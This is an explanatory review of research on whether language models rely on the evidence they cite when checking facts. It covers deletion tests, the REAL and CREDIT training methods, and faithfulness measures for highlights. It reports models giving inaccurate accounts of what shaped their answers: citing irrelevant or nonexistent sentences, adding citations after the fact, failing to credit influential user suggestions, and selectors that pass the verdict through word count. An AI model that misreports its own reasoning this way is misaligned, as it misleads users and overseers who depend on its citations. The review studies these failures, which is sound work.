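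*One Fact, Many Places* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of redundancy in long documents with charts and tables. In the main sample, 19.5% of the questions had a copy of a necessary fact outside the gold evidence. The true figure is probably higher, because a language model annotated the questions, and when two people checked 60 of them, most of the errors they found were missed copies. When a copy was present, ContextCite gave the gold passage about a third of the score it gave to passages without copies. All the copies together scored about as much as a single passage without copies, so ContextCite split the credit among them.

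They also took questions that a model had answered correctly, hid either the gold evidence or every known copy of the fact, and asked them again. The table shows the percentage of answers that stayed correct. Each model had between 25 and 32 such questions.

| Model | Gold evidence hidden | Every known copy hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 86.2 | 31.0 |
| InternVL3 8B | 76.9 | 30.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 93.8 | 53.1 |
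| Qwen3 4B (text only) | 76.0 | 20.0 |

About half of these answers depended on the fact but not on the passage annotated as gold evidence. A tester who hid only that passage would miss this and conclude that most of the answers didn't depend on the evidence. Some facts were still visible in places that the annotation had missed, so the 53.1% figure for GPT-6.1 Sol doesn't mean that it answered half the questions from memory.

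Treating all copies as one piece of evidence solves part of the problem. In the Crawford example, removing both sentences together lowers the probability by the full 0.45. But as Yuan and colleagues point out, no combination of removals can show which copy the model read.

A low score can also mean that the model already knew the answer, and a removal test may not distinguish this from redundancy. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) describes a rule for separating information the model took from the text from what it already knew, called parametric knowledge. The rule removes each piece of text in turn and calculates that piece's share of the total fall in the response's log-probability. Pieces with at least an average share count as information from the text, and the rest count as parametric knowledge. If no removal lowers the probability, everything counts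 as parametric knowledge. By this rule, the verifier in the Crawford example would have used neither sentence, although the two together raised its probability from 0.50 to 0.95.

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested whether ContextCite can tell answers that come from the retrieved passages from answers that come from the model's memory. They replaced a value, such as a date, with a false one throughout the passages and asked the question again. They counted the original answer as coming from the passages if the new answer contained the false value, and as coming from memory if the new answer kept the old value. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, ContextCite scored 0.507 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The estimate is rough, with a 95% interval from 0.41 to 0.61, because only 35 answers came from memory.

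Abbas and colleagues think this happens because removing a passage takes away support for every possible answer at once, instead of forcing the model to choose between the passage and its memory. If other passages or the model's memory can supply the same answer, the probability of that answer hardly falls, whichever source the model had used.

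## Do language models rely on the evidence they cite?

Language models rely only partly on the evidence they cite, and how much they rely on it varies by model. In one test on FEVER, researchers deleted the sentences each model had cited and asked for its verdict again. A small Llama model's accuracy fell by less than half, and a Gemini model's fell by three quarters. Models, including some released in 2026, are also poor at reporting what influenced their answers.

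Reliance is harder to test in language models because a model that learned in training that Joan Crawford married four times can cite the sentence giving that number without relying on it. Bussotti and colleagues couldn't rule this out for the evidence Claude 3.5 Sonnet selected.

### Deleting the citations and asking again

Deng and colleagues designed a removal test called Fact-Ablated Evaluation. The verifier receives a claim and a document, and returns a verdict and the numbers of the sentences that justify it. The testers delete those sentences and run the verifier again on the rest of the document. They do this for four rounds, each time deleting the sentences the verifier just cited. Once the document no longer settles the claim, a verifier that relies on it should answer NEI.

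The test counts correct verdicts instead of measuring confidence, so it also works on models whose probabilities aren't available. Because it deletes whole sentences, the remaining text looks more normal than a document with scattered words missing.

Every claim in the test is either supported or refuted. Deng and colleagues left out NEI claims because they would have needed a retriever to find documents for them. An NEI verdict therefore always counts as an error, and a fall in accuracy after a deletion is the desired result. If a₀ is the accuracy before any deletion and aᵣ the accuracy after round r, the three scores are:

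Immediate Sensitivity: IS = 1 − a₁ / a₀

End-State Retention: ER = 1 − a₄ / a₀

Ideal Offset: IO = 1 − (a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + a₄) / 4

Deng and colleagues multiply the scores by 100, and higher is better for all three. Two of the names are confusing, because a high End-State Retention means the verifier retained few of its correct verdicts, and a high Ideal Offset means it came close to the ideal. The Ideal Offset also isn't divided by the initial accuracy, so a verifier that is often wrong from the start gets a better score, and one that answered NEI to everything would get a perfect 100.

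The Crawford document shows why one round isn't enough. Each verifier in the table starts with the correct verdict, "supported".

| Verifier | Round 1 | Round 2 | Rounds 3 and 4 | IS | ER | IO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relies on the document, cites both sentences | NEI | NEI | NEI | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Relies on the document, cites one sentence at a time | Supported | NEI | NEI | 0 | 100 | 75 |
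| Answers from memory | Supported | Supported | Supported | 0 | 0 | 0 |

After losing the count sentence, the verifier in the second row correctly uses the divorce sentence, yet its Immediate Sensitivity is as low as that of the verifier that does not use the document. End-State Retention distinguishes the two verifiers.

### Four models on FEVER

The accuracies after deletion in this table were calculated from the published scores. For Llama 3.1 8B, for example, an IS of 43.79 means accuracy fell from 83.08% to 83.08% × (1 − 0.4379), or about 46.7%.

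| Verifier | Accuracy at the start | After round 1 | After round 4 | IS | ER | IO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 87.2 | 39.3 | 19.0 | 54.91 | 78.21 | 71.27 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 80.8 | 20.1 | 1.3 | 75.15 | 98.33 | 90.72 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 83.2 | 27.5 | 3.8 | 66.95 | 95.45 | 84.98 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.1 | 46.7 | 26.7 | 43.79 | 67.85 | 62.83 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary fine-tuning | 96.2 | 85.8 | 85.6 | 10.75 | 11.02 | 14.36 |
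| Llama 3.1 8B, trained with REAL | 95.7 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 99.06 | 99.99 | 99.69 |

The first four rows list models as their developers released them. Fine-tuning is further training on a particular task, and REAL is Deng and colleagues' own version of it.

Deletions rarely made the verifiers guess at random. Direct switches between "supported" and "refuted" averaged at most 1% on FEVER, so accuracy fell mostly because the verifiers switched to "not enough information" (NEI), as they should.

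Deng and colleagues conclude that off-the-shelf language models rely more on parametric knowledge than on the evidence, but the table doesn't support so general a claim. Three of the four models lost more than half of their accuracy after one round, and Gemini and Qwen had almost none left after four. The conclusion fits Llama better, since it kept 56% of its accuracy after the first round and 32% after the last.

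The scores also don't distinguish between the ways a model can keep its verdict after losing the evidence it cited. In one example, a Llama model checked the claim that Queen is a British rock band formed in London. When the sentence that says so was removed, the model kept its verdict and cited a different sentence that didn't justify it. In other cases, verifiers kept the verdict and cited nothing, or cited sentence numbers that didn't exist. An irrelevant citation is more likely to mislead a user than a missing one.

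### Is it memory?

If a model gives the same verdict after the sentences it highlighted are deleted, it didn't need those sentences to reach it. The verdict could have come from what the model learned in training, from evidence still in the document, or from the wording of the claim.

Leftover evidence must explain some of the persistence on FEVER, as Deng and colleagues acknowledge, because annotators often marked only part of the valid evidence. Poor citations also leave evidence behind, because the test deletes only the sentences the verifier cited, even if it used others. Llama gave the correct verdict for 83.1% of the claims, but it both gave the correct verdict and cited at least one gold sentence for only 76.3%. For the roughly 7% of claims where it was correct but cited no gold sentence, the first round left all the gold evidence in place. Over two-fifths of the sentences Llama cited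 weren't gold, so later rounds may have missed some of the evidence too.

Leftover evidence is a weaker explanation for what persists after four rounds. If most documents still contained enough evidence to settle the claim by then, Gemini's accuracy would probably have been higher, but it was close to zero. The comparison isn't exact because each verifier deletes different sentences.

The differences between datasets give the best support for the idea that the models answered from memory. After four rounds, GPT-4o mini still gave the right verdict on 19% of FEVER claims, but on only about 1% of those in SciFact and 2% of those in Climate-FEVER and Check-COVID. Llama's accuracy was 27% on FEVER, 19% on Climate-FEVER and 6% on SciFact and Check-COVID. The models' training data probably contains far more about the films and bands in FEVER than about the findings of individual research papers.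 It may also include FEVER itself, which has been public since 2018, so the models could have memorized the labels as well as the facts.

In *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2026) gave five open models claims without evidence and asked whether each claim was supported or refuted. The models scored between 61% and 64% on a balanced sample from FEVEROUS, where guessing would give 50%. With the gold evidence, they scored between 76% and 82%. Memory or the wording of the claims therefore helped the models, but much less than the evidence did.

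The Climate-FEVER results are less impressive than they look. Llama 3.1 8B scored 72% from the claim alone, but the precision and recall figures imply that about 72% of the claims have the same label, so a verifier that always gave that label would do as well. Llama 3.1 70B scored 83% from the claim alone and 84% with evidence, so its high accuracy is almost no reason to think it used the evidence.

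A similar check, giving Llama no document but still allowing NEI, would help interpret the deletion test. If 27% of Llama's verdicts were correct, leftover evidence would not be needed to explain the result after round four. The check would not show whether Llama relied on memory or on the wording of the claims. To separate these, a tester could use claims about invented people, which have the usual wording but which no model can remember.

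### Looking inside the model

Deng and colleagues also looked for signs of memory in the network. They ran the same claims under two prompts, one that supplied the evidence and told the model to rely strictly on it, and one that supplied no evidence and told the model to use general knowledge. For each prompt, they kept the most active neurons, which together made up 90% of the network's total activity. The two sets overlapped by 73.3%, and each included some neurons that the other did not.

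They treat the neurons specific to the second prompt as a sign of parametric knowledge that may compete with the evidence. But the prompts differ in their instructions and in whether they contain a document, and either difference could change which neurons activate. The analysis also doesn't test whether these neurons caused any verdict to persist.

A second analysis follows the model's internal state, a long list of numbers, just before it writes its answer. Let h⁽⁰⁾ be the state with the full document, h⁽ʳ⁾ the state after r rounds of deletion, and h⁽ᴷ⁾ the state when the model has only the claim and its general knowledge. The measure is:

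alignment = cos( h⁽ʳ⁾ − h⁽⁰⁾, h⁽ᴷ⁾ − h⁽⁰⁾ )

Alignment equals 1 if the deletions move the state straight towards the knowledge-only state and 0 if they move it at right angles to that direction. Llama's alignment rose with each round on three of the four datasets, while the REAL-trained version's alignment changed less. On SciFact, Llama's alignment rose only from 0.427 to 0.456.

Deng and colleagues interpret the rise as the model falling back on its memory. Any model should show some rise, because deleting sentences makes the prompt more like one with no document. This doesn't explain why the REAL-trained model behaved differently, since its documents shrank too. However, a model's state just before it answers should largely reflect the answer it is about to give. After a deletion, Llama is often about to write "supported" or "refuted", as it would with no document, while the REAL-trained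 model is about to write NEI. The models' states may therefore differ only because their verdicts differ, which wouldn't show where those verdicts came from.

### Training a verifier to give up its verdict

REAL, short for Rigorous Evidence Ablation Learning, uses each training claim twice. The first copy has the full document S and the usual target, which is the correct label l and the gold evidence E. The second copy has the document without the gold evidence, and its target is NEI with no citation. The loss is:

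loss = −log P(l, E | claim, S) − log P(NEI, no citation | claim, S without E)

The second term penalises a verifier for keeping its verdict after the evidence is removed. But if the annotators missed a valid sentence, training on the second copy would teach the verifier to answer "not enough information" (NEI) even though some evidence remains. To reduce this problem, Deng and colleagues had three language models search each document for further evidence, and added the sentences that most of them chose.

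After Llama was trained on FEVER alone, its Immediate Sensitivity rose to 99.06 on that dataset. It was between 92 and 96 on the three other datasets, where no correct verdicts remained after four rounds. The extra evidence had little effect on these scores but helped the verifier cite the right sentences. Without it, the verifier's citation F1 on Climate-FEVER fell from 66.7 to 41.3.

Ordinary fine-tuning seems to have made Llama much worse at abstaining, since its accuracy was still 85.6% after four rounds. Deng and colleagues attribute this to parametric knowledge. A simpler explanation is that they excluded "not enough information" (NEI) claims from the training data, so the ordinary version was apparently never trained on an example where NEI was the right answer. Training rewarded it for always choosing "supported" or "refuted", and it continued to do so afterwards.

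A fine-tuned model could also learn to choose the right label without any evidence. The fine-tuned Llama's 85.6% accuracy is less than seven points above what the claim-only classifier in *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* reached without NEI claims. The cues that Schuster and colleagues found in the wording of FEVER's claims could therefore explain most of Llama's remaining accuracy, with little need for memory. Wording is a less likely explanation for the off-the-shelf models, because they weren't trained specifically to label FEVER claims.

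A fairer comparison would be to fine-tune Llama on FEVER's own NEI claims, paired with documents on the same topic. If that model abstained nearly as often as the REAL-trained one, the benefit would come from training on NEI examples, and deleting evidence would just be a convenient way to make them.

REAL's score should also be interpreted with caution, because its training resembles the test. A verifier could learn to look for a sentence that resembles the claim, answer NEI if there is none, and otherwise choose between "supported" and "refuted" from memory or wording. It would score close to 100 even though the content of the evidence never affected its choice between the two. Changing a fact in the evidence, as in the test with edited Wikipedia sentences, would reveal this problem, but Fact-Ablated Evaluation only deletes text.

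REAL may also make a verifier less accurate than ordinary fine-tuning does on some datasets. On Climate-FEVER, accuracy was 74.9% with REAL and 84.5% with ordinary fine-tuning, though the two methods differed little on the other three datasets and REAL beat the off-the-shelf Llama on all four. Climate-FEVER supplies isolated sentences from several sources, and the REAL-trained verifier may have learned to abstain when evidence looks limited. The ordinary fine-tuned version rarely abstains, which helps on a test without NEI claims.

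### Should a verifier that knows the answer abstain?

Llama is right about the band when it continues to support the claim about Queen, but Fact-Ablated Evaluation counts this as a failure because FEVER's labels describe what the evidence shows.

The case for abstaining depends on what the user needs the verdict for. A journalist who needs a source gains nothing from a verdict without one, and the model's knowledge may be out of date. Someone who only wants to know whether a claim is true might prefer a correct answer from the model's memory to no answer. Both would be better served by a verdict marked as unsupported by the document than by one with an irrelevant sentence attached.

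Verifiers can also abstain too readily. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* describes a system built around a 9-billion-parameter model that wrongly labelled 34 supported or refuted claims as "not enough information" (NEI). In 33 of these cases, the model was given the complete gold evidence. It abstained in 15 of them. In the other 18, it gave a definite verdict, but the system changed it to NEI because it failed automatic checks.

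To enforce reliance on evidence, one check required the model to have rated at least one passage as agreeing with its verdict, with a confidence of 0.6 or more. For the claim that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions, the model found the right passage and reasoned that it refuted the claim, but then entered "supported" as its verdict. Because no passage agreed with that verdict, the check changed it to "not enough information" (NEI). On AVeriTeC, the checks lowered accuracy by six points, to 65.0%.

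### Does the cited text support the verdict?

Whether the cited text justifies the verdict is a separate question from whether the model relied on it. In *The Warrant Gap*, Dey and Collomosse (2026) measure justification with the Warranted Supports Proportion (WSP), the share of a verifier's "supported" verdicts for which the cited text entails the claim, meaning that the claim must be true if the text is. They use a separate language-processing model to check for entailment.

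On FEVER, Llama 3.1 8B had an accuracy of 81.7% but a WSP of only 47.8%. Gemma 2 9B scored 88.7% and 49.7%, and Qwen3 4B scored 88.2% and 68.7%. At first sight, these scores suggest that a third to a half of the "supported" verdicts had inadequate citations.

Most of this gap on FEVER probably comes from the measure. Each claim came with a single piece of evidence, the gold sentence. In Dey and Collomosse's comparison with the human labels, the entailment model found support for 61.6% of the "supported" verdicts that were correct and 8.1% of those that were wrong. About 88% of the verdicts were correct. Those rates alone would produce a WSP of 0.88 × 61.6 + 0.12 × 8.1, or about 55%, and the average for the three models was 55.4%. The entailment model may have missed genuine support, or the verifiers may have quoted too little of the gold sentence. Dey and Collomosse describe WSP as a conservative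 lower bound.

The gap is more credible where verifiers must choose among retrieved documents. A Gemini model judged 77% of Qwen3 4B's sampled evidence sufficient on FEVER, but fewer than half on two datasets with retrieved evidence. Typical failures include text about the right event but the wrong date, or pieces from several documents that don't describe the same event.

Even a perfect WSP would not show that a model relied on the evidence it cited. A model that has memorized Crawford's four marriages can cite the count sentence without using it, so it passes this test but fails the deletion test. If a model misreads the count sentence and cites it for a claim of five marriages, it fails this test and passes the deletion test. Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful only if it both supports the statement and influenced it. By their definition, the citation of the misread sentence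 is not faithful, although it would show a developer where the error came from.

### Planted words and matching names

Wallat and colleagues looked for citations added after the fact by Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model trained to answer from documents. They took short phrases from its answers, such as "Emperor penguin", appended each one to a document the model hadn't cited for it, and asked the same question again. A bare phrase at the end of a document gives no information, so a model that relied on the document's content should ignore it.

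When the model repeated the original phrase, it cited the altered document 12% of the time if the document was random, 57% if it had earlier judged the document relevant but not cited it, and 55% if it had cited the document for something else.

Wallat and colleagues describe this as up to 57% of citations lacking faithfulness. The figure is better understood as how often the model cited a document they had altered, not as a share of citations in ordinary use. A relevant document may also have supported the answer before they added the phrase. They acknowledge that the test assumes the added text doesn't change how the model arrives at its answer. The contrast with random documents suggests that Command R+ was doing more than matching words, though matching words probably played a part.

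*How Do LLMs Cite?* found signs of such matching inside Llama 3.1 8B. The experiment ran each question twice, once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one, then copied internal values from one run into the other to see which ones made the model start a citation. For the question about Uganda's capital, copying the values at the word "Uganda" in the question was enough to restore or prevent the citation. Those values seemed to encode that the name also appeared in the document. The values at the answer, "Kampala", were not among those with the largest effect.

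The model may therefore decide whether to cite in parallel with producing its answer, not as a result of it. Consistent with this, strengthening the parts of the network that favoured citations restored over 90% of the missing ones and barely changed the accuracy of the answers. This evidence comes from one small model answering simple questions about single facts, and a fact-checker comparing several passages may work differently.

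### Asking the model what it relied on

A developer could also ask the model which words mattered. Brandl and Eberle (2024) did this with four older Llama and Mistral models in *Comparing zero-shot self-explanations with human rationales in text classification*. The models judged the sentiment of film reviews and looked for signs of forced labour in news articles, and after a correct answer they had to pick the words that justified it. On English reviews, three of the models picked words that agreed moderately well with people's choices (kappa between 0.53 and 0.60). Highlights computed by tracing the output back through the network hardly agreed with people's choices.

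Brandl and Eberle then masked the highlighted words and measured how much the model's confidence fell. It fell by broadly similar amounts whether the words were chosen by the model, by people or by the computed method. Brandl and Eberle conclude that self-explanations are good explanations for these tasks. But the people who marked the reviews knew nothing about these models, and masking the words they chose had about as much effect. The models may therefore have chosen words using the same general sense of which words express an opinion, without any special access to what they had used.

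Those models are now old, but newer ones are also bad at reporting what influenced their answers. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, tested eleven leading commercial models with general-knowledge questions. Each prompt included a user's tentative suggestion of an answer and asked the model to end with a line naming any supplied information its answer depended on. To test whether the suggestion mattered, they asked each question four more times without it. They called the suggestion influential if the model gave the suggested answer in the original run but at most once in the four repeats.

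| Model | Credited the suggestion when it was influential | Credited it when it was not |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10% | 2% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 17% | 4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 23% |
| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 65% |

A model that credited suggestions at random would have equal percentages in both columns, and GPT-5 mini came close to this. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol rarely credited suggestions that hadn't influenced them, but they also didn't mention most of the suggestions that had. Suggestions seldom changed the leading models' answers, so the first column for Claude Opus 5.5 is based on only 126 cases.

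Models may tend not to report that a user's guess swayed them, since a guess is not evidence. With passages, they can make the opposite error and credit one that did not influence their answer. Zhou and colleagues gave Qwen3 8B science questions, each with a passage arguing for a wrong answer. The model credited the passage in 98% of the cases where the passage influenced its answer, but also in 65% of the cases where it did not. A fact-checker makes the same error when it cites evidence its verdict didn't need.

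In *Cited but Not Consulted*, Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026) tested seven open models on legal questions. The models named the correct authority in at least two thirds of their answers. When the researchers substituted another authority and kept the facts of the case, the verdict changed in 30% to 77% of cases from the European Court of Human Rights and the US Supreme Court, but in at most 22% on a test about precedents. These figures are hard to interpret because two laws can lead to the same verdict. Also, the precedent test changed only the name of the case, leaving the information needed to answer in the surrounding text.

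Zhou and colleagues made the models' reports more accurate by training the models on the results of the removal test. Their method, CREDIT, keeps each of the model's answers but rewrites the last line so that it names the supplied information only if removing it would have changed the answer. On the science passages, this raised Qwen3 8B's balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on influential and non-influential passages, from 0.66 to between 0.77 and 0.84. REAL trains a verifier to change its verdict when the evidence is removed, whereas CREDIT trains the model only to report what its answer depended on. A verifier trained with CREDIT could still support the Crawford claim from memory, but it should then report that it did not rely on the document.

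## Can a model be trained to give highlights that are both faithful and plausible?

Training can make highlights both faithful and plausible to some extent. When one FEVER model learned from human highlights, adding a reward for faithfulness barely reduced its agreement with people. Without human highlights to learn from, the model matched people's choices poorly, and the faithfulness reward made the match worse. Models that select text before judging it can also learn to signal the verdict by which words they select, regardless of what those words mean.

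### Adding explanation quality to the loss

Training usually rewards a verifier for correct verdicts and sometimes for highlighting the sentences that people marked. In *Diagnostics-Guided Explanation Generation*, Atanasova and colleagues added terms to the training objective for other properties of a good explanation. Their BERT model reads the claim and the whole document together, gives each sentence an importance score between 0 and 1, and uses these scores in its verdict. On FEVER, the highlight is the sentence with the highest score.

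For faithfulness, they select sentences at random, with each sentence's score as its chance of selection. They then run the model on the selected sentences alone and on the remaining sentences alone. Training maximises this reward:

reward = (verdicts unchanged with the selection alone) − (verdicts unchanged with the rest alone) − |share selected − target share|

The last term stops the model from selecting the whole document.

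The data-consistency term penalises the model if its sentence scores change when ten random words are hidden. The confidence-indication term penalises it if its confidence in the verdict is hard to predict from the sentence scores:

data-consistency loss = |scores on the full text − scores with words hidden|

confidence-indication loss = |actual confidence − confidence predicted from the scores|

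Neither term measures whether the highlight is right. A model that always highlighted the first sentence would have a perfect data-consistency score.

The table shows the results on FEVER for models that also learned from human marks.

| Training | Verdict accuracy | Sentence F1 | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human marks | 89.4 | 93.9 | 80.1 |
| With data consistency | 89.7 | 94.4 | 80.8 |
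| With faithfulness | 89.6 | 93.3 | 75.4 |
| With confidence indication | 87.9 | 93.8 | 78.5 |

The model trained on human marks alone produced very plausible highlights, but its verdicts hardly depended on them. Its verdict stayed the same for 85.1% of claims when it was given only the highlighted sentence, and for the same percentage when it was given everything except that sentence.

The faithfulness term raised the first figure to 97.4% and lowered the second to 83.6%, while sentence F1 fell by only 0.6 points. The highlight was now sufficient for nearly every verdict but still seldom necessary. Atanasova and colleagues suggest that the documents contain other evidence and that the model may have learned shortcuts.

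One example is the claim that Zoey Deutch did not portray Rosemarie Hathaway in *Vampire Academy*. Before the change, the model highlighted a sentence giving Deutch's date of birth and profession. Afterwards it highlighted the sentence about the role. It refuted the claim with 99% confidence both times.

### Do the two goals pull apart without human marks?

Atanasova and colleagues also trained the model without human marks. The table gives sentence F1.

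| Training | FEVER | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Human marks | 93.9 | 73.8 |
| No human marks | 56.1 | 50.0 |
| No human marks, with faithfulness | 51.6 | 64.6 |
| No human marks, with data consistency | 46.9 | 63.8 |
| No human marks, with confidence indication | 57.5 | 60.0 |

They conclude that a model needs human highlights to learn to make the right predictions for the right reasons. On FEVER, rewarding faithfulness lowered agreement with people, but on film reviews it raised agreement by almost 15 points.

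Claim wording may explain the difference. On FEVER, the model can often reach its verdict from the claim alone, so the reward does little to steer it toward the sentence people marked. Film reviews, like the beer reviews in Lei and colleagues' test, have no separate claim that could give away the answer.

But the fall on FEVER is weak evidence of a conflict, because both unsupervised scores may be close to chance. According to the paper's appendix, F1 is averaged over classes, which here would mean averaging the scores for marked and unmarked sentences. In a twelve-sentence document with one marked sentence, picking one sentence at random would then score about 50. The joint accuracy in the first table fits this reading. If 93.8% were ordinary recall, at most about 17% of claims could have a wrong verdict or a missed sentence, so joint accuracy could not be as low as 80.1%.

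Atanasova and colleagues blame the low unsupervised scores on their model's design. It reads all the sentences together, so information spreads between them and they all seem about equally important. Glockner and colleagues' model, which reads each sentence separately, did much better without human marks.

The added terms may also have made the model rely a little more on the document. When it was given only the claim, its F1 on verdicts fell from 75.6 to between 68.2 and 73.5. Accuracy fell by at most two points, so the model could still largely use the shortcut of judging the claim without the document.

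### Masking words and sentences together

Si and colleagues leave the verifier unchanged and train a separate explainer for it. Their method, CURE, learns one mask for words and another for sentences, and a word stays in the highlight only if both masks keep it. The loss is a weighted sum:

loss = λ₁ fidelity + λ₂ consistency + λ₃ sentence salience + λ₄ word salience + λ₅ size

- Fidelity is the distance between the verifier's raw scores for the labels on the full evidence and on the highlight alone.
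- Consistency penalises disagreement between the masks. If the word mask kept "children" in the Crawford document but the sentence mask dropped that sentence, this term would rise.
- Sentence salience rewards agreement with human marks, while word salience rewards agreement with gradient-based scores, because the training data has no marked words.
- Size penalises long highlights.

CURE's sentence highlights are therefore supervised and its word highlights are not.

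Si and colleagues tested it on three datasets whose claims need several pieces of evidence: HoVer, which uses Wikipedia, and LIAR-PLUS and PolitiHop, which contain political claims. They compared it with other methods, including DiffMask, which also learns masks for a fixed model, and VMask, which learns word masks while training the classifier. On HoVer, the verifier was 80.0% accurate with all the evidence.

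| Method | Fidelity distance (lower is better) | Words kept in gold sentences | Words kept in other sentences | Accuracy from the highlight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CURE | 0.23 | 70% | 18% | 77.0 |
| DiffMask | 1.16 | 18% | 6% | 71.5 |
| VMask | – | 54% | 34% | 74.4 |
| LIME | 0.84 | 10% | 3% | 50.0 |
| SHAP | 2.61 | 74% | 68% | 59.8 |

CURE had the lowest fidelity distance on all three datasets, but its training directly minimises this distance. It also kept far more text than DiffMask or LIME, which makes the verifier's output easier to reproduce. Because the claim stays intact, a verifier that ignored the evidence would give a distance near zero for any highlight.

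The PolitiHop result is weaker than it looks. Accuracy was 69.5% with both CURE's and LIME's highlights. LIME's macro-F1 was 27.3, which a verifier would get by always choosing the most common of the three labels, and CURE's was only 32.4.

CURE's word highlights matched people's choices better than LIME's or VMask's. Three annotators marked about a fifth of the words for 150 HoVer claims. CURE had a macro-F1 of 67.5, compared with 54.2 for LIME and 52.5 for VMask. A random fifth of the words would score about 50, so only CURE was far above chance.

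Training on sentences marked by humans seems to have made the highlights more faithful on two datasets and less faithful on the third. When Si and colleagues removed the training term that used these marks, the fidelity distance, which is lower for more faithful highlights, rose from 0.23 to 0.35 on HoVer and from 0.27 to 0.31 on LIAR-PLUS, but fell from 0.32 to 0.26 on PolitiHop.

They also asked three people with a background in language processing to rate word highlights for 50 claims on a scale of 1 to 5. CURE did best on correctness and faithfulness. DiffMask did best on leaving out redundant words, because it hid almost everything. The raters scored faithfulness by how well a reader could work out the verifier's verdict from the highlighted words. A highlight can score well on this even if the verifier never used it, so the rating is closer to a measure of plausibility.

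Si, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Denoising Rationalization for Multi-hop Fact Verification via Multi-granular Explainer*, present the same method with the same results. The main change is in emphasis. They call a highlight noisy if it includes words from irrelevant evidence, and they rename the earlier consistency score "noiselessness":

noiselessness = 1 − (share of words kept in irrelevant sentences / share kept in relevant ones)

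This goal can conflict with faithfulness. If a verifier bases its verdict on an irrelevant sentence, a faithful highlight should include that sentence so a developer can see the mistake. CURE is trained to leave it out, but this training doesn't change the verifier. The fidelity term limits the problem by requiring the remaining words to produce a similar output. But if a relevant sentence could also have produced the verdict, CURE will tend to highlight it, even if the verifier used the irrelevant one.

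### Scoring well on the training target

A model trained to do well on a measure will usually do well on it, so a good score is weak evidence that its explanations have improved. Atanasova and colleagues accept this and call their test of the trained properties a "control experiment". Measures that the training didn't target provide better evidence. For example, training for data consistency raised their model's accuracy on film reviews from 87.4% to 90.0%.

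Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, provide a stronger example from question answering and summarisation. They trained a language model to choose citations using a reward from removal tests:

reward = log p(statement | cited sentences only) − log p(statement | everything else)

Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.95 to the statement that Crawford married four times when given only the count sentence, and 0.94 when given everything except that sentence. Citing the sentence earns a reward of 0.01. If the probability is 0.96 with only the count and divorce sentences and 0.80 without them, citing both earns 0.18. The reward therefore favours citing all the sentences that could have produced the statement.

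For each statement, the model proposes ten sets of citations, and the set with the highest reward is selected. Further training then teaches the model to prefer the selected sets to its original citations. Citation F1 rose from 73.8 to 77.9, based on GPT-4o's ratings of whether the cited sentences supported each statement.

That model had already learned from annotated citations. But Chuang and colleagues also applied the same reward to a Llama model trained only to imitate ContextCite's highlights, and its F1 rose from 65.7 to 69.9. Training for faithfulness therefore improved plausibility without any human highlights. This approach may work better here than on FEVER because a model can often guess a verdict from the claim but usually can't guess a detailed statement from the question.

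Citing more text makes it easier to earn a high reward. To keep length alone from distinguishing the preferred citations, Chuang and colleagues added random nearby sentences to the original citations whenever these were shorter than the preferred ones. Citations still grew from 84 to 106 tokens on average, but their precision rose on all five datasets, so the model wasn't merely padding them.

Other developers reward plausibility directly. *Veri-R1* (2025) trains a fact-checking model with a reward for overlap with the gold evidence, and gives full credit for a supported or refuted verdict only if the model found all of that evidence. This discourages lucky guesses with poor citations, but it doesn't make the verdict depend on the evidence. REAL, the method from Deng and colleagues, targets reliance instead by training the model to change its verdict when the evidence is removed.

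A model can also score high on a training target while giving plainly wrong explanations. In *Decodable but Not Faithful*, Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026) trained language models so that the internal representations of their written explanations would predict a checking program's output. On a coding task, these predictions matched the program's output 98.6% of the time, yet the explanations described unrelated algorithms.

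### Can selecting evidence first block misleading text?

If a model judges only the text it selects, it should be able to ignore a misleading sentence by not selecting it. To check this, Chen and colleagues also ran their planted-sentence test on BERT models that read the full text. The table shows the average results for sentences planted at the start and at the end.

| Model | Original accuracy | With a misleading sentence | Fall |
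|---|---|---|---|
| Reads everything | 90.7 | 77.9 | 12.8 |
| Reads everything, trained on human marks | 91.9 | 77.1 | 14.8 |
| Selects first (VIB) | 87.8 | 82.6 | 5.2 |
| Selects first (SPECTRA) | 84.0 | 76.5 | 7.6 |
| Selects first (VIB), trained on human marks | 90.2 | 81.4 | 8.8 |

VIB, Paranjape and colleagues' selector, and SPECTRA are both unsupervised. Selecting sentences first reduced the damage from the planted sentence but did not prevent it. When the planted sentence was at the start, VIB selected the marked sentence without the planted one for only 32% of claims. It was right on 91.1% of those claims, compared with 83.3% of the claims where it selected both sentences.

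The protection also depends on the task. On hotel reviews, a planted sentence lowered accuracy by 20.2 points for the model that read everything, and by 34.8 and 43.2 points for the two selectors. The selectors had learned to pick adjectives such as "dirty", even when the planted sentence used them to describe a car.

Chen and colleagues then inserted two random Wikipedia sentences into each training document and trained the selector to leave them out. After this training, the unsupervised VIB model made the clean selection for 65% of claims, and a misleading sentence lowered its accuracy by only 0.6 points. The random sentences were unrelated to the claims, so the selector had learned something more general than how to detect one kind of attack.

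### Passing the verdict through the choice of words

The most serious objection to select-then-predict models is that the selector can decide the verdict itself. *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (2021) describes a selector that runs an ordinary classifier on the full text, then picks the first word if the prediction is positive and the first two words if it is negative. The predictor can recover the answer just by counting the words. For the Crawford claim, the highlight would be "Joan" for one verdict and "Joan Crawford" for the other. The final prediction depends only on the highlight, but the highlight doesn't show why the classifier reached its verdict.

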